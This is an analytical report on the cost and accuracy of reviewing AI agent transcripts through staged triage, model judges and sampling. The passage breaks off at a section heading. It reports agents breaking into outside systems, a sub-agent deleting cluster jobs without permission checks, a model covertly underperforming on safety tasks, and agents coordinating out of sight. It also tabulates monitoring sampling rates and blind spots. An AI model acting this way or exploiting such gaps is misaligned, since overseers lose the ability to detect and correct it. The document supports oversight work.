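Anthropic usually read only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, but the price of reading them all was probably not the main obstacle. At current list prices, a staged search of 481 million transcripts would cost about $3 million. Having a strong model read every one in full would cost about $115 million, a little over 1 per cent of the company's quarterly spending on computing. Following up suspicious cases costs far more per transcript, because it takes a person's time or a lot more work by AI agents.

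### The cost of a staged review

A staged review runs a cheap check on every transcript and spends more only on those that look suspicious. Its total cost is

C = N × (c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃)

Here N is the number of transcripts, c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of a full reading by a model, and c₃ is the cost of a person's time on one case. p₂ and p₃ are the fractions of all N transcripts that reach the model and the person, respectively.

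Anthropic has published two of these values for its wider search, N (about 481 million) and p₂ (1.9 per cent). The other values below are assumptions.

The first is an average transcript length of 115,000 tokens, with each token roughly three-quarters of an English word. The figure comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and logged about 2.5 billion tokens. It may be somewhat high, because an agent resends earlier steps each time it calls the model.

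The first check can be an ordinary text search, since software can find network and web addresses without a language model. At four bytes per token, the 481 million transcripts come to about 221 terabytes. If searching costs $5 per terabyte, this check costs about $1,100.

In the second stage, Claude Opus 5.5 reads each flagged transcript and writes a 1,000-token assessment. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists batch rates of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the normal rates because the customer can wait for the answer. Each transcript therefore costs 24 cents. Finally, suppose one in 1,000 of these transcripts goes to a person, who spends half an hour on it at $100 an hour.

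| Stage | Transcripts | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 481 million | far below a cent | $1,100 |
| Reading by Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2 million | $0.24 | $2.2 million |
| Review by a person | 9,200 | $50 | $460,000 |

The total is about $2.7 million, or just over half a cent per transcript in the archive. Anthropic's cost would be lower, because it does not pay list price for its own models.

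This estimate depends most on transcript length. If the flagged transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, the second stage would cost about $276,000, and at a million tokens it would cost $18.5 million. Flagged transcripts are probably longer than average, because a long transcript has more chances to contain a web address. Giving the model only the 5,000 tokens around a flagged address would reduce the cost of the second stage to about $184,000, but the model might then miss an earlier instruction that shows whether the agent was allowed to make the connection.

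A less selective first stage is affordable too. Each additional percentage point of the archive sent to Opus 5.5 adds about $1.2 million. But human review costs more than the model once more than about one in 200 of the second-stage transcripts goes to a person.

### What it would cost to read everything

| Method | Cost per transcript read in full | Total for 481 million |
|---|---|---|
| Text search, then Opus 5.5, then people | – | $2.7 million |
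| Haiku 5.5 reads everything | $0.006 | $2.9 million |
| Opus 5.5 reads everything | $0.24 | $115 million |
| Fable 5.2 reads everything | $0.48 | $231 million |
| People read everything | $600 | $289 billion |

Only the first row includes the cost of following up on what the readers flag. The last row assumes that a person needs six hours to read 115,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Reading the whole archive would take 1.6 million people one year.

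Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, could read every transcript for little more than the staged search costs. Its price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so the estimate assumes that the reviewer splits each transcript in two. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the same standard rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as for Haiku 5.5, 10 cents per million tokens read.

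A developer could therefore replace the text search with a cheap model and keep the later stages, for a total of about $5.6 million if the model passed on the same share of transcripts. This would cost more but broaden the search, since even a weak model might detect misbehaviour that didn't involve the internet.

These sums are small for a leading AI company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The staged search would cost about 0.03 per cent of that, and a full reading by Opus 5.5 would cost about 1.2 per cent. A small firm or university group that tests agents has a much smaller budget but also far fewer transcripts.

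### The METR and Redwood investigation

The best public evidence of what a deeper review costs comes from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. METR estimates that the work used roughly $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

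The credits come to about $308 per transcript, nearly 1,300 times the 24 cents in the staged example. This is an upper bound on the cost of reviewing a transcript, because the credits also paid for sorting the messages and for experiments.

Part of the difference is due to length. Reading a transcript of five million tokens once with Opus 5.5 would cost about $10, and the transcript would have to be split into at least five pieces because the model can take in only a million tokens at a time. But $308 would pay for some 30 such readings. The investigators wanted to know how and why some 1,200 agents had worked together, which is harder to establish than whether an agent had misbehaved. They had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them and search the transcripts repeatedly for different kinds of behaviour. A search for unknown incidents needs only the first reading, and the more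 expensive work can wait until an incident is found.

Before the review, OpenAI had used a cheap text search for the message board's address to select 1,196 of the transcripts from an evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents. At $308 each, reviewing even 20,000 transcripts would have cost more than $6 million.

The investigators also had to filter the message board's records. They kept 1.2 million of about 20 million entries, selecting those that began with "zz", the prefix agents used for messages. With an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the entries they had set aside and found no sign of deliberate communication. Other reviewers would benefit from doing the same, because otherwise they can't tell what the first stage of a staged review has missed.

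AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages. At three minutes a page, one person would need more than 50 hours to read those pages, and checking them against the transcripts would take even longer. The investigators therefore had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it.

If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, a person would need about 180 years of working time to read all 1,300 once, at a cost of more than $32 million. METR says an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

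Processing speed also limited the review in this case. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. Reading 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each takes 2 hours 43 minutes at the first rate and 16 minutes at the last. At 400 million tokens a minute, the second stage of the search through Anthropic's archive would take about 44 hours, while reading the whole archive would take 96 days. A staged review therefore costs less and also detects misbehaviour sooner, unless the developer can set aside far more computing power for the task.

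### Published costs from agent benchmarks

Researchers who test agents on benchmarks face the same problem on a smaller scale. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run. They then analysed 2,184 of the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to check transcripts against written criteria. The model was GPT-5, which at the time cost $1.25 per million tokens read. At that price, reading those transcripts once would cost about $310. Reading all 2.5 billion tokens from the full set of runs once would cost about $3,100, or 8 per cent of what the runs cost.

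The cost of review rises with the number of questions asked. Kapoor and colleagues looked for six kinds of behaviour, including cheating and misuse of tools. Reading all the runs separately for each behaviour, at full price, would cost nearly half as much as the runs themselves. The team also had to check some of the results by hand, going through 116 transcripts.

Through the analysis, the team discovered that one agent's built-in examples came from the test, which invalidated every result obtained with that agent. By then, they had spent $1,000 on those evaluations. Reading the first few transcripts would have cost less than a dollar each and might have saved most of that money.

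Caching makes additional questions about a transcript much cheaper, because the supplier stores the text the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Having Opus 5.5 read a 115,000-token transcript ten times, once for each question, costs $4.60 at normal rates, not counting the answers. With caching, the same ten questions cost about 78 cents.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 checked benchmark tasks for faults at an average cost of about 60 cents a task, so auditing a benchmark of 500 tasks costs between $200 and $400. The paper credits caching with keeping the cost below a dollar a task. The agent examined the tasks rather than transcripts of runs, but in both cases a model rereads a long text several times.

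Looking for patterns across a whole set of transcripts costs more than checking them one by one against a known list. *Insights Generator* (2026) compares five systems that do this. A single coding agent cost about $5 per analysis and took 15 minutes, while the most expensive system averaged $44 and took 48 minutes. That system averaged about $17 on one benchmark and $71 on another with longer transcripts.

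### What a random sample can find

Reading a random sample is the simplest way to save money. The chance that it includes at least one of k bad runs is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, where f is the share read. If a team had read 0.2 per cent of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or 282 transcripts, the chance of including any of the six bad runs would have been about 1.2 per cent.

To find the sample size needed for a given chance P, the formula can be turned round:

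f = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

A random sample needs to include about 39 per cent of the transcripts, or some 55,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of six bad runs.

Small samples also lead to very long delays. If agents produce b bad runs a month and a team reads a random share f of all runs, the average wait before the team reads a bad one is

1/(f × b) months

If one run a month is bad and the team reviews 0.2 per cent of transcripts, it will take an average of 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to find the first bad run. The team has an even chance of still having found nothing after 28 years. Reviewing 10 per cent reduces the average wait to ten months, which is still longer than Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed.

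Having people read a sample of transcripts can cost more than having a model read all of them. At six hours each, the 282 sampled transcripts would cost $169,000 in staff time, while Opus 5.5 could read all 141,006 for about $34,000. If the model flagged 1 per cent of them and a person spent half an hour on each flagged transcript, the total would be about $104,000. Longer transcripts would raise both reading costs roughly in proportion.

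The model could miss most of the bad runs and still find more than a review of the sample would. If it caught only one bad run in ten, it would find 50 times as many as a perfect reader who saw 0.2 per cent of all runs.

Choosing which transcripts to read helps for the same reason. Suppose a text search flags 1.9 per cent of runs, including 90 per cent of the bad ones. A team that reads a random tenth of the flagged runs reads only 0.19 per cent of all runs. But each bad run has a 9 per cent chance of being read, and the team has about a 43 per cent chance of reading at least one of six bad runs.

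Random samples are more useful for common behaviour. If agents misbehave in 1 per cent of runs, a sample of 282 has a 94 per cent chance of including a case. If a sample of n transcripts contains no bad runs, the true rate is probably below roughly 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). For 282 transcripts that limit is about 1.1 per cent, so there could still be 1,500 bad runs among 141,006. A developer can also use a small random sample to check the transcripts that its automated stages rejected, but a clean result doesn't prove that they contain nothing serious.

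### Falling prices and a growing workload

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The fall slows as a performance level ages, to 4.7-fold a year after two years, and they call benchmarks an imperfect guide to real costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another, so the rate that applies to transcript review is uncertain.

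Meanwhile, the volume of transcripts is growing. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which allows for both more runs and longer ones. If the volume of transcripts grows at that rate and the price of reading falls 13-fold a year, the cost of reading everything falls by about 65 per cent a year. If the price falls only 4.7-fold, the cost stays almost flat, and if it falls 3.2-fold, the cost rises by more than 40 per cent.

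Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents in the near future, if they run on cheap models. If each produced one 115,000-token transcript a day, reading all the transcripts with Haiku 5.5 would cost about $12 million a day, spread across all the companies that run the agents.

A developer may not get the full benefit of falling prices, because its reviewing model has to improve as its agents do. An older model gets cheaper every year but may be too weak to interpret what a much stronger agent is doing. The list price of Anthropic's Opus models has fallen from $15 per million tokens read for Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, to $4 for Opus 5.5. That is less than a fourfold fall in over a year, so a developer that always used the newest Opus model could see its costs rise.

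One way to deal with this uncertainty is to give review a fixed share of the computing budget. A reviewing model can read a transcript once, whereas the agent had to process its growing record at every step. If the two models have similar prices, review should therefore remain much cheaper than running the agent, as it was in the benchmark runs.

Falling prices are a weak reason to postpone a review. Each transcript needs only one reading, so at a given price, daily reviews cost about the same as yearly ones. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a reading that cost 24 cents in August would have cost about $1.07 in January. That difference matters across millions of transcripts, and it might make sense to leave low-risk ones for later. But for a hacking evaluation in which an agent might attack a real company, finding out about an attack seven months sooner is worth an extra 83 cents per transcript.

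People's time does not get cheaper in the same way. Suppose that in a year the archive in the staged example is 4.6 times as large, the model costs a thirteenth as much, and the same share of transcripts goes to human reviewers. The model's reading then costs $0.8 million instead of $2.2 million, but human review rises from $460,000 to $2.1 million. The total is slightly higher, and human review accounts for almost three-quarters of it. The automated stages would have to send people fewer harmless transcripts to reduce the total.

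## Automated triage of suspicious episodes

Triage sorts episodes so that people read only the most suspicious. This lets a few reviewers cover an archive they could never read in full. But serious misbehaviour is so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Each extra stage that removes false alarms also loses some real cases. In tests, the precision of automated judges has ranged from 12 to 100 per cent. Some kinds of misbehaviour also do not show up in any single transcript.

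### The stages of a triage pipeline

Suppose a developer wants to find runs in which an agent left its test environment and broke into somebody else's systems. A full pipeline has five stages:

1. A cheap filter searches every transcript for fixed patterns, such as public network addresses, and sets aside those without any.
2. A language model, called the judge, reads each remaining transcript and grades it against a rubric, a written description of what counts as misbehaviour.
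3. A second judge or filter checks the flagged transcripts. It may be a different model, or a lookup of who had permission to do what.
4. A person reads what is left and decides which cases are real.
5. The developer uses those decisions to correct the rubric, then runs the new version on the old transcripts as well.

The first stage works only if the misbehaviour leaves a predictable pattern. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to measure how often agents had refused hacking exercises. The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models' wording varied widely, including between generations. Network addresses are a better target, since an agent usually has to name a server to reach it.

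### How to build a judge

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database.
3. Explore them, partly by hand.
4. Turn the general question into specific signals.
5. Build the scanner.
6. Validate it against human labels.
7. Use the results.

The third step often changes the question, though it is tempting to skip. In their example, the team began by asking why a model had scored unexpectedly badly. Reading some low-scoring transcripts showed them that agents were declining key steps or giving up halfway, so they decided to build a scanner for refusals.

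They built it with Inspect Scout, an open-source library that the company Meridian Labs developed with AISI. Inspect Scout stores the transcripts and runs text searches or model judges over them. It requires each grade to include an explanation and references to the relevant messages, and it can compare the grades with human labels.

Much of their advice is about how judges go wrong. Some start doing the agent's task instead of grading it, so the instructions have to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. Some report things that are not in the transcript, which is less likely if they have to cite the passage. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of long transcripts, so splitting them can help. An "other" category lets the judge record behaviour that the rubric's writers didn't foresee.

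The refusal scanner sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples labelled by a researcher on the team, it chose the right category 99 per cent of the time. During this check, the team also found that some agents had abandoned the task while claiming it was unsolvable or the environment was broken, so they added this to the definition of an indirect refusal. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so other behaviour will probably be harder to classify. A developer also has to repeat the validation whenever it changes the judge's model, because another model may apply the same rubric differently.

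Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that Kapoor and colleagues used on their benchmark runs, works in a similar way. The team started with simple questions and refined them, usually into a full decision tree for when to flag a run. On one web benchmark, for example, a run counted as a tool-use failure if the agent failed at the same navigation step at least twice in a row without changing its approach. Such a rule is easy to check but narrow, since an agent that alternated between two useless clicks would not match it.

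### Why most flags are false

The precision of a judge depends on how common the misbehaviour is as well as on how good the judge is. Let π be the share of runs that are bad, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of good runs that the judge flags by mistake. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved a break-in. If a judge with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent had read them all, it would on average have flagged 5.4 of those six runs and 1,410 of the other 141,000. That is about 260 false alarms for every break-in detected.

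Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would still be only about 0.4 per cent if the judge caught all six. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would help much more, raising precision to 3.7 per cent. For half the flags to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only about one good run in 26,000.

False alarms also cause delay. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each flagged run and works eight hours a day, 1,415 flags take 88 working days. A bad run at a random place in the queue waits 44 working days on average, about two months, even if the judge flagged it within minutes.

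A filter that takes little compute can improve precision by removing good runs before the judge sees them. In Anthropic's wider search, the text scan selected 1.9 per cent of transcripts for further review. If a similar scan selected 1.9 per cent of the 141,006 runs, including all six bad ones, the judge would read about 2,700 runs and wrongly flag 27. About one flag in six would then be real. This estimate is optimistic because the selected runs would be those that look most like break-ins, so the judge would probably make more mistakes on them than on the rest.

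### What a second judge gains and loses

Suppose that the developer uses no text scan but adds a second judge, which passes on 90 per cent of the bad runs it receives and 5 per cent of the good ones. A third judge has the same error rates. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the expected numbers are:

| Runs remaining | Bad runs | Good runs | Share that are bad | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
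| Before triage | 6 | 141,000 | 0.004% | 100% |
| After the first judge | 5.4 | 1,410 | 0.4% | 90% |
| After the second judge | 4.9 | 71 | 6% | 81% |
| After the third judge | 4.4 | 3.5 | 55% | 73% |

The second judge reduces the reviewer's work from 88 days to less than five, but it also discards about half a real break-in on average. That is probably worthwhile, because few organisations would finish reading 1,415 flags that are nearly all false. The third judge discards almost as many real cases but saves only about four more days. For misbehaviour as serious as breaking into a company, a developer should probably use only two judges and have a reviewer read the remaining flags.

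Triage does not always miss cases at random. The later stage of Anthropic's offline monitor dropped both of Claude Mythos Preview's job deletions, probably because its rubric was too narrow. Such a rubric will miss every case of the same kind, however many transcripts the judge reads.

### Triage at Anthropic

The share of bad runs that reach a person depends on coverage as well as on the judges:

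coverage × recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 × …

Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its offline monitor did not cover all agent activity. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in a category of activity that it sampled at only 0.2 per cent. With two judges as good as those in the example, overall recall for such incidents would have been about 0.16 per cent, and better judges could have raised it to 0.2 per cent at most. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

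The monitor also had weaknesses that an agent or employee could exploit. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking it in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The report says there are simple ways to disable monitoring, but Anthropic describes them only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are.

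The same risk report contains an unusually complete example of triage, although it concerns misuse by people rather than agents. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and give feedback. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a filter against biological-weapons content was not working on the system they use, while about 50,000 people held 133 million conversations there. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have flagged.

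To find out what it had missed, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. After Anthropic excluded those and the work of red-teamers, whose job is to provoke harmful answers, 62 conversations remained. Staff read all of them and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

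The judge flagged only about one conversation in 111,000, far below the false-positive rates in the earlier examples. This shows that flags can be rare when the target looks nothing like ordinary conversations. Nobody has published the judge's recall, so it is unclear how many harmful conversations it missed.

The second stage removed 95 per cent of the flags, mainly by using information the judge lacked about who was talking to the model and why. Such a filter needs few resources and does not repeat the judge's mistakes, but it relies on everyone in the trusted group being trustworthy. The Next Web notes that Anthropic concedes an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Unless staff checked the red-teamers' conversations in some other way, the filter would have hidden such an attacker from them.

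### How accurate the judges are

Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of Docent's flags by hand, using a different type of behaviour on each of two benchmarks and repeating one type on a third:

| What Docent flagged | Benchmark | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an instruction | Web research | 49 | 87% |
| Breaking an instruction | Airline customer service | 36 | 94% |
| Checking its own work | Reproducing scientific results | 31 | 100% |

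Recall was not measured, because finding what a judge has missed in long, complicated transcripts is much harder than checking what it has flagged.

High precision is easier to achieve when the behaviour is common. On the web benchmark, Docent flagged a broken instruction in 45 per cent of successful attempts and 67 per cent of failed ones. If 13 per cent of the flags on successful attempts were wrong, the judge wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of all successful attempts. At most 61 per cent of successful attempts were free of violations, so it wrongly flagged nearly one in ten of those. At the same false-positive rate, 141,000 good runs would produce more than 13,000 false alarms.

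Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) also measured recall in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They used Inspect Scout to build scanners for four faults that can make a test result meaningless: the agent can see the answer, its tools are broken, the required answer format is unclear, or the answer is easy to guess. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran the scanners with identical instructions. The team tuned the scanners on one set of transcripts, then tested them unchanged on another, where human reviewers graded 742 transcripts.

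Faults were rare, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The team therefore aimed to sample 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results to represent the full set. The two models graded transcripts from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. The team also tried combining the two models' grades, using either the higher grade or the average rounded down. The table gives recall first and precision second.

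| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Higher grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible | 70% / 39% | 42% / 62% | 75% / 37% | 39% / 64% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% / 37% | 45% / 31% | 61% / 30% | 15% / 40% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% / 62% | 44% / 69% | 93% / 58% | 52% / 79% |
| Broken tools | 74% / 16% | 17% / 12% | 78% / 15% | 10% / 17% |

Using the higher grade caught the most faults but usually raised more false alarms than averaging the grades. For rare and serious misbehaviour, the higher grade is better for the first stage, because nobody can recover a case discarded there. Averaging suits a later stage, where the aim is to save reviewers' time.

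The results for GPT-5.4 also show the effect of rarity in real data. Its precision was 62 per cent for guessable answers and 16 per cent for broken tools, although it wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of sound transcripts for guessable answers (14 per cent, against 11 per cent). The published error rates imply that about 20 per cent of transcripts had a guessable answer but only about 3 per cent had broken tools. If guessable answers had been as rare as broken tools, GPT-5.4's precision in finding them would also have been about 16 per cent.

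Many errors arose because the scanner lacked information about what the test's designers intended. In one benchmark, installing missing software is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often treated it as a fault that the software was missing. In another, a set of hacking exercises, the scanners for leaked answers flagged almost every transcript, probably because the exercises require finding hidden information. A judge that looks for break-ins in capture-the-flag runs has the same problem unless it has a list of the permitted targets.

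Misunderstandings like these make a second judge less useful than the calculation above suggests. If the second judge shared the mistake behind half of the first judge's 1,410 false alarms, about 740 would remain after the second stage instead of 71. Mohl and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model disagreed less than the two different models did. A developer therefore gains more from using a different model as the second judge than from asking the same model twice, and more still from giving the second judge different information.

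The scanners found real faults that people could easily have overlooked. In one coding task, the agent searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it, including the comments. GPT-5.4 cited the message where the agent read the fix and the later one where the agent used it, so a reviewer could confirm the finding without reading everything in between.

These figures could be too high or too low. Reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. But Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximise performance, and they regard their results as a lower bound. The recall figure for broken tools with GPT-5.4 is based on only ten confirmed cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 42 to 100 per cent.

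A usable measurement of recall needs an estimated 100 confirmed cases. If six in 141,006 runs involve a break-in, a developer would have to search about 2.4 million runs thoroughly to find 100. So the developer has little choice but to test its judges on artificial cases, or on the few real ones it has.

### When reviewers disagree about the label

Simple rules can be less reliable than they look, even when they agree with people most of the time. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15 per cent of the time. One of their automatic detectors recorded that the agent had checked a result whenever the agent entered a calculation from an earlier step again.

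A human reviewer found a genuine check in only six of 81 transcripts. The detector found four of the six and reported 12 checks that had not happened, a recall of 67 per cent and a precision of 25 per cent. Many of the false reports came from agents stuck in a loop. The detector agreed with the reviewer on 67 transcripts, or 83 per cent, but one that always answered "no" would have agreed on 75, or 93 per cent.

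Cohen's kappa is a better measure in such cases because it subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers "yes". A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With p₀ at 0.83 and pₑ at 0.76, κ is only 0.29. When Kapoor and colleagues compared two models as judges of broken instructions, κ was 0.82.

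The reviewer had chosen which transcripts to read and could see the automatic labels, so Adeniji and colleagues also asked two people to label 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing those labels. The two agreed with each other no better than the detector had agreed with the first reviewer (κ = 0.29 again). An automated judge cannot score well against labels on which people disagree. It is fairly clear whether an agent entered a stranger's server, but whether it was reckless or deceptive may be harder to agree on, as with what counts as a check. For such behaviour, a developer should first find out whether two of its own reviewers agree.

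Correcting a detector also changes the statistics it produces. A second detector in the study tracked whether the agent had gone on to use the calculator's wrong result. For one model, the detector's results were inconclusive in 56 of 155 cases. After the team reviewed its mistakes and improved it, only six were inconclusive on the same transcripts. As with OpenAI's improved monitor, such a correction can look like a change in the agents' behaviour. A developer can avoid this by recording which version of the rubric produced each grade and rerunning the new version on old transcripts.

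The revised detector then agreed with the human reviewer in all 19 comparable cases, but some of those cases had guided the revision. Adeniji and colleagues therefore treat the perfect score as an upper limit. The fifth stage of a triage pipeline carries the same risk, because a rubric corrected using last month's mistakes will look better on last month's transcripts than on new ones. A fair test needs cases that were not used to correct the rubric.

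### Misbehaviour that no single transcript shows

Triage flags episodes that look suspicious by themselves, so it can miss misbehaviour that consists of doing slightly worse over many episodes. OpenAI reported such a case in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. One of its models completed about 10 per cent of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when framed as research into making models more capable.

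An agent that fails a hard task has usually done nothing wrong, and this model failed most items under either framing. Under the safety framing, it left 90 of every 100 items incomplete. If that framing only ever turned successes into failures, the model would have completed six of those 90 under the other framing, so the safety framing caused only about one failure in 15. A judge that flagged every failure would be wrong about 14 times out of 15, and a failure that the framing did cause might look just like an honest mistake.

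Written reasoning could reveal the behaviour if the model wrote that it was holding back. If the model writes only that it ran into a problem, the judge has to work out whether the problem was real. The refusal scanner of Dubois and colleagues could detect an agent that gave up and called the task unsolvable, but somebody would have to attempt the task to decide whether the agent was right.

A developer can see the difference by comparing groups of runs. By the usual statistical standard, a study needs about 490 independent items under each framing to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 10 and 16 per cent. A developer grading 50 items a week under each framing would need almost ten weeks. Detection latency for this kind of misbehaviour depends on how quickly evidence accumulates, so reading each transcript sooner would not shorten it.

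The two groups also have to be alike in everything except the framing, because other differences can distort the comparison. Adeniji and colleagues found that, for one model, runs in which the calculator had made an error were about 26 percentage points less accurate than runs without one. Part of this gap arose because agents that were already struggling used the calculator more often, and so met more errors. When the team compared runs only by whether the first calculation was wrong, which was a matter of chance, the gap shrank to 8.4 points. Safety tasks might likewise be harder than other research, so a fair test gives the model equivalent tasks under both framings.

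Judging one episode at a time can also miss cooperation between agents. Some of the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in the summer of 2026 could have looked like ordinary notes in a single transcript. A judge would need to see which later agents read them and what those agents did next. A developer can look for such links by searching for files, accounts or addresses that appear in several unrelated runs, and then give the judge all those runs together.

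## What the records leave out

A later review can find misbehaviour only in records that somebody made, kept and included in the search. Its coverage is therefore a product of three shares:

coverage = share recorded × share still kept × share searched

If a company records 95 per cent of its agents' activity, keeps 90 per cent of those records and searches 90 per cent of those, the review covers about 77 per cent of the activity. A better scanner cannot reveal anything in the other 23 per cent. Misbehaviour may also be more common there, because a shortcut that removes a safeguard sometimes removes the record too. This happened at least twice at Anthropic, according to its August 2026 risk report.

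### Activity that nobody recorded

A sub-agent running without permission checks deleted jobs on a computing cluster, and Anthropic's staff found out only through the damage. An employee had given the main agent an open-ended task. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI or checking it with its offline monitor, although the cluster held very sensitive resources, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Without a record, the company still cannot confirm that the deletions were a mistake.

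People tend to notice when their jobs disappear, so this deletion may have been discovered quickly. If a sub-agent had instead copied data without breaking anything, people would have had no damage to notice and no monitoring record to search. Even Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could not include unlogged runs.

Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. When the risk report came out, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

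The setting that switched off the biological-weapons filter for Anthropic's contractors also switched off the filter's log, but the company still had the conversations to check. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website yage.ai, notes that the company's previous risk assessment, in February, left out the contractors' system, and recommends keeping logging on even when someone turns off the blocking.

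### Activity recorded but not checked

Anthropic checked only part of the agent activity it recorded. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company's description of its offline monitoring, including the rates, and ai.rud.is gives the same rates. They apply to the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic widened its monitoring.

| Internal activity | Share checked | What the monitor read |
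|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | 100% | The reply only |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | The reply only |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | 25% | The prompt and the reply |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | The prompt and the reply |
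| Any traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | The prompt and the reply |

The monitoring covered most internal users but not all. Even where one monitor read every reply, it did not see the prompt, which might have shown whether the agent had permission. A second monitor read both the prompt and the reply, and also checked everything the first one flagged. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from agent scaffolds reached this second monitor at some point.

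The rate of 0.2 per cent is well supported. The claim that all the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating fell into that category is not well supported, because it comes only from ai.rud.is and fits poorly with the AISI case, which ai.rud.is treats as the main reason for the change. AISI ran those tests itself, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. The claim is more plausible for the incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations, since the company says it generally reviewed only a sample of those.

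The effect of a 0.2 per cent rate also depends on what the company samples. If it samples whole runs, a bad run has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked. If it samples single exchanges with the model, a run of 2,000 exchanges would have four in the sample on average. The monitor would probably check some of the run but might miss the misbehaviour.

Anthropic also left out steps in which the agent called no tool, and some uses other than coding, though it logged most of those uses. Mowshowitz objects that an agent could plan or try to persuade a user in steps without a tool call, and argues that every output should have some random chance of being checked. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, they did not name them. This is only mildly reassuring,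 because a model that intended to use a gap would have a reason not to mention it.

A search can also leave out records by accident, as Anthropic's first search did with the January transcript. Outsiders can judge a negative result only if they know which records the search covered. In September, a week before Anthropic announced the fourth incident, Rep. Casar's office was still asking whether the company could confirm that the three it had disclosed were the only ones.

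### Evidence outside the transcript

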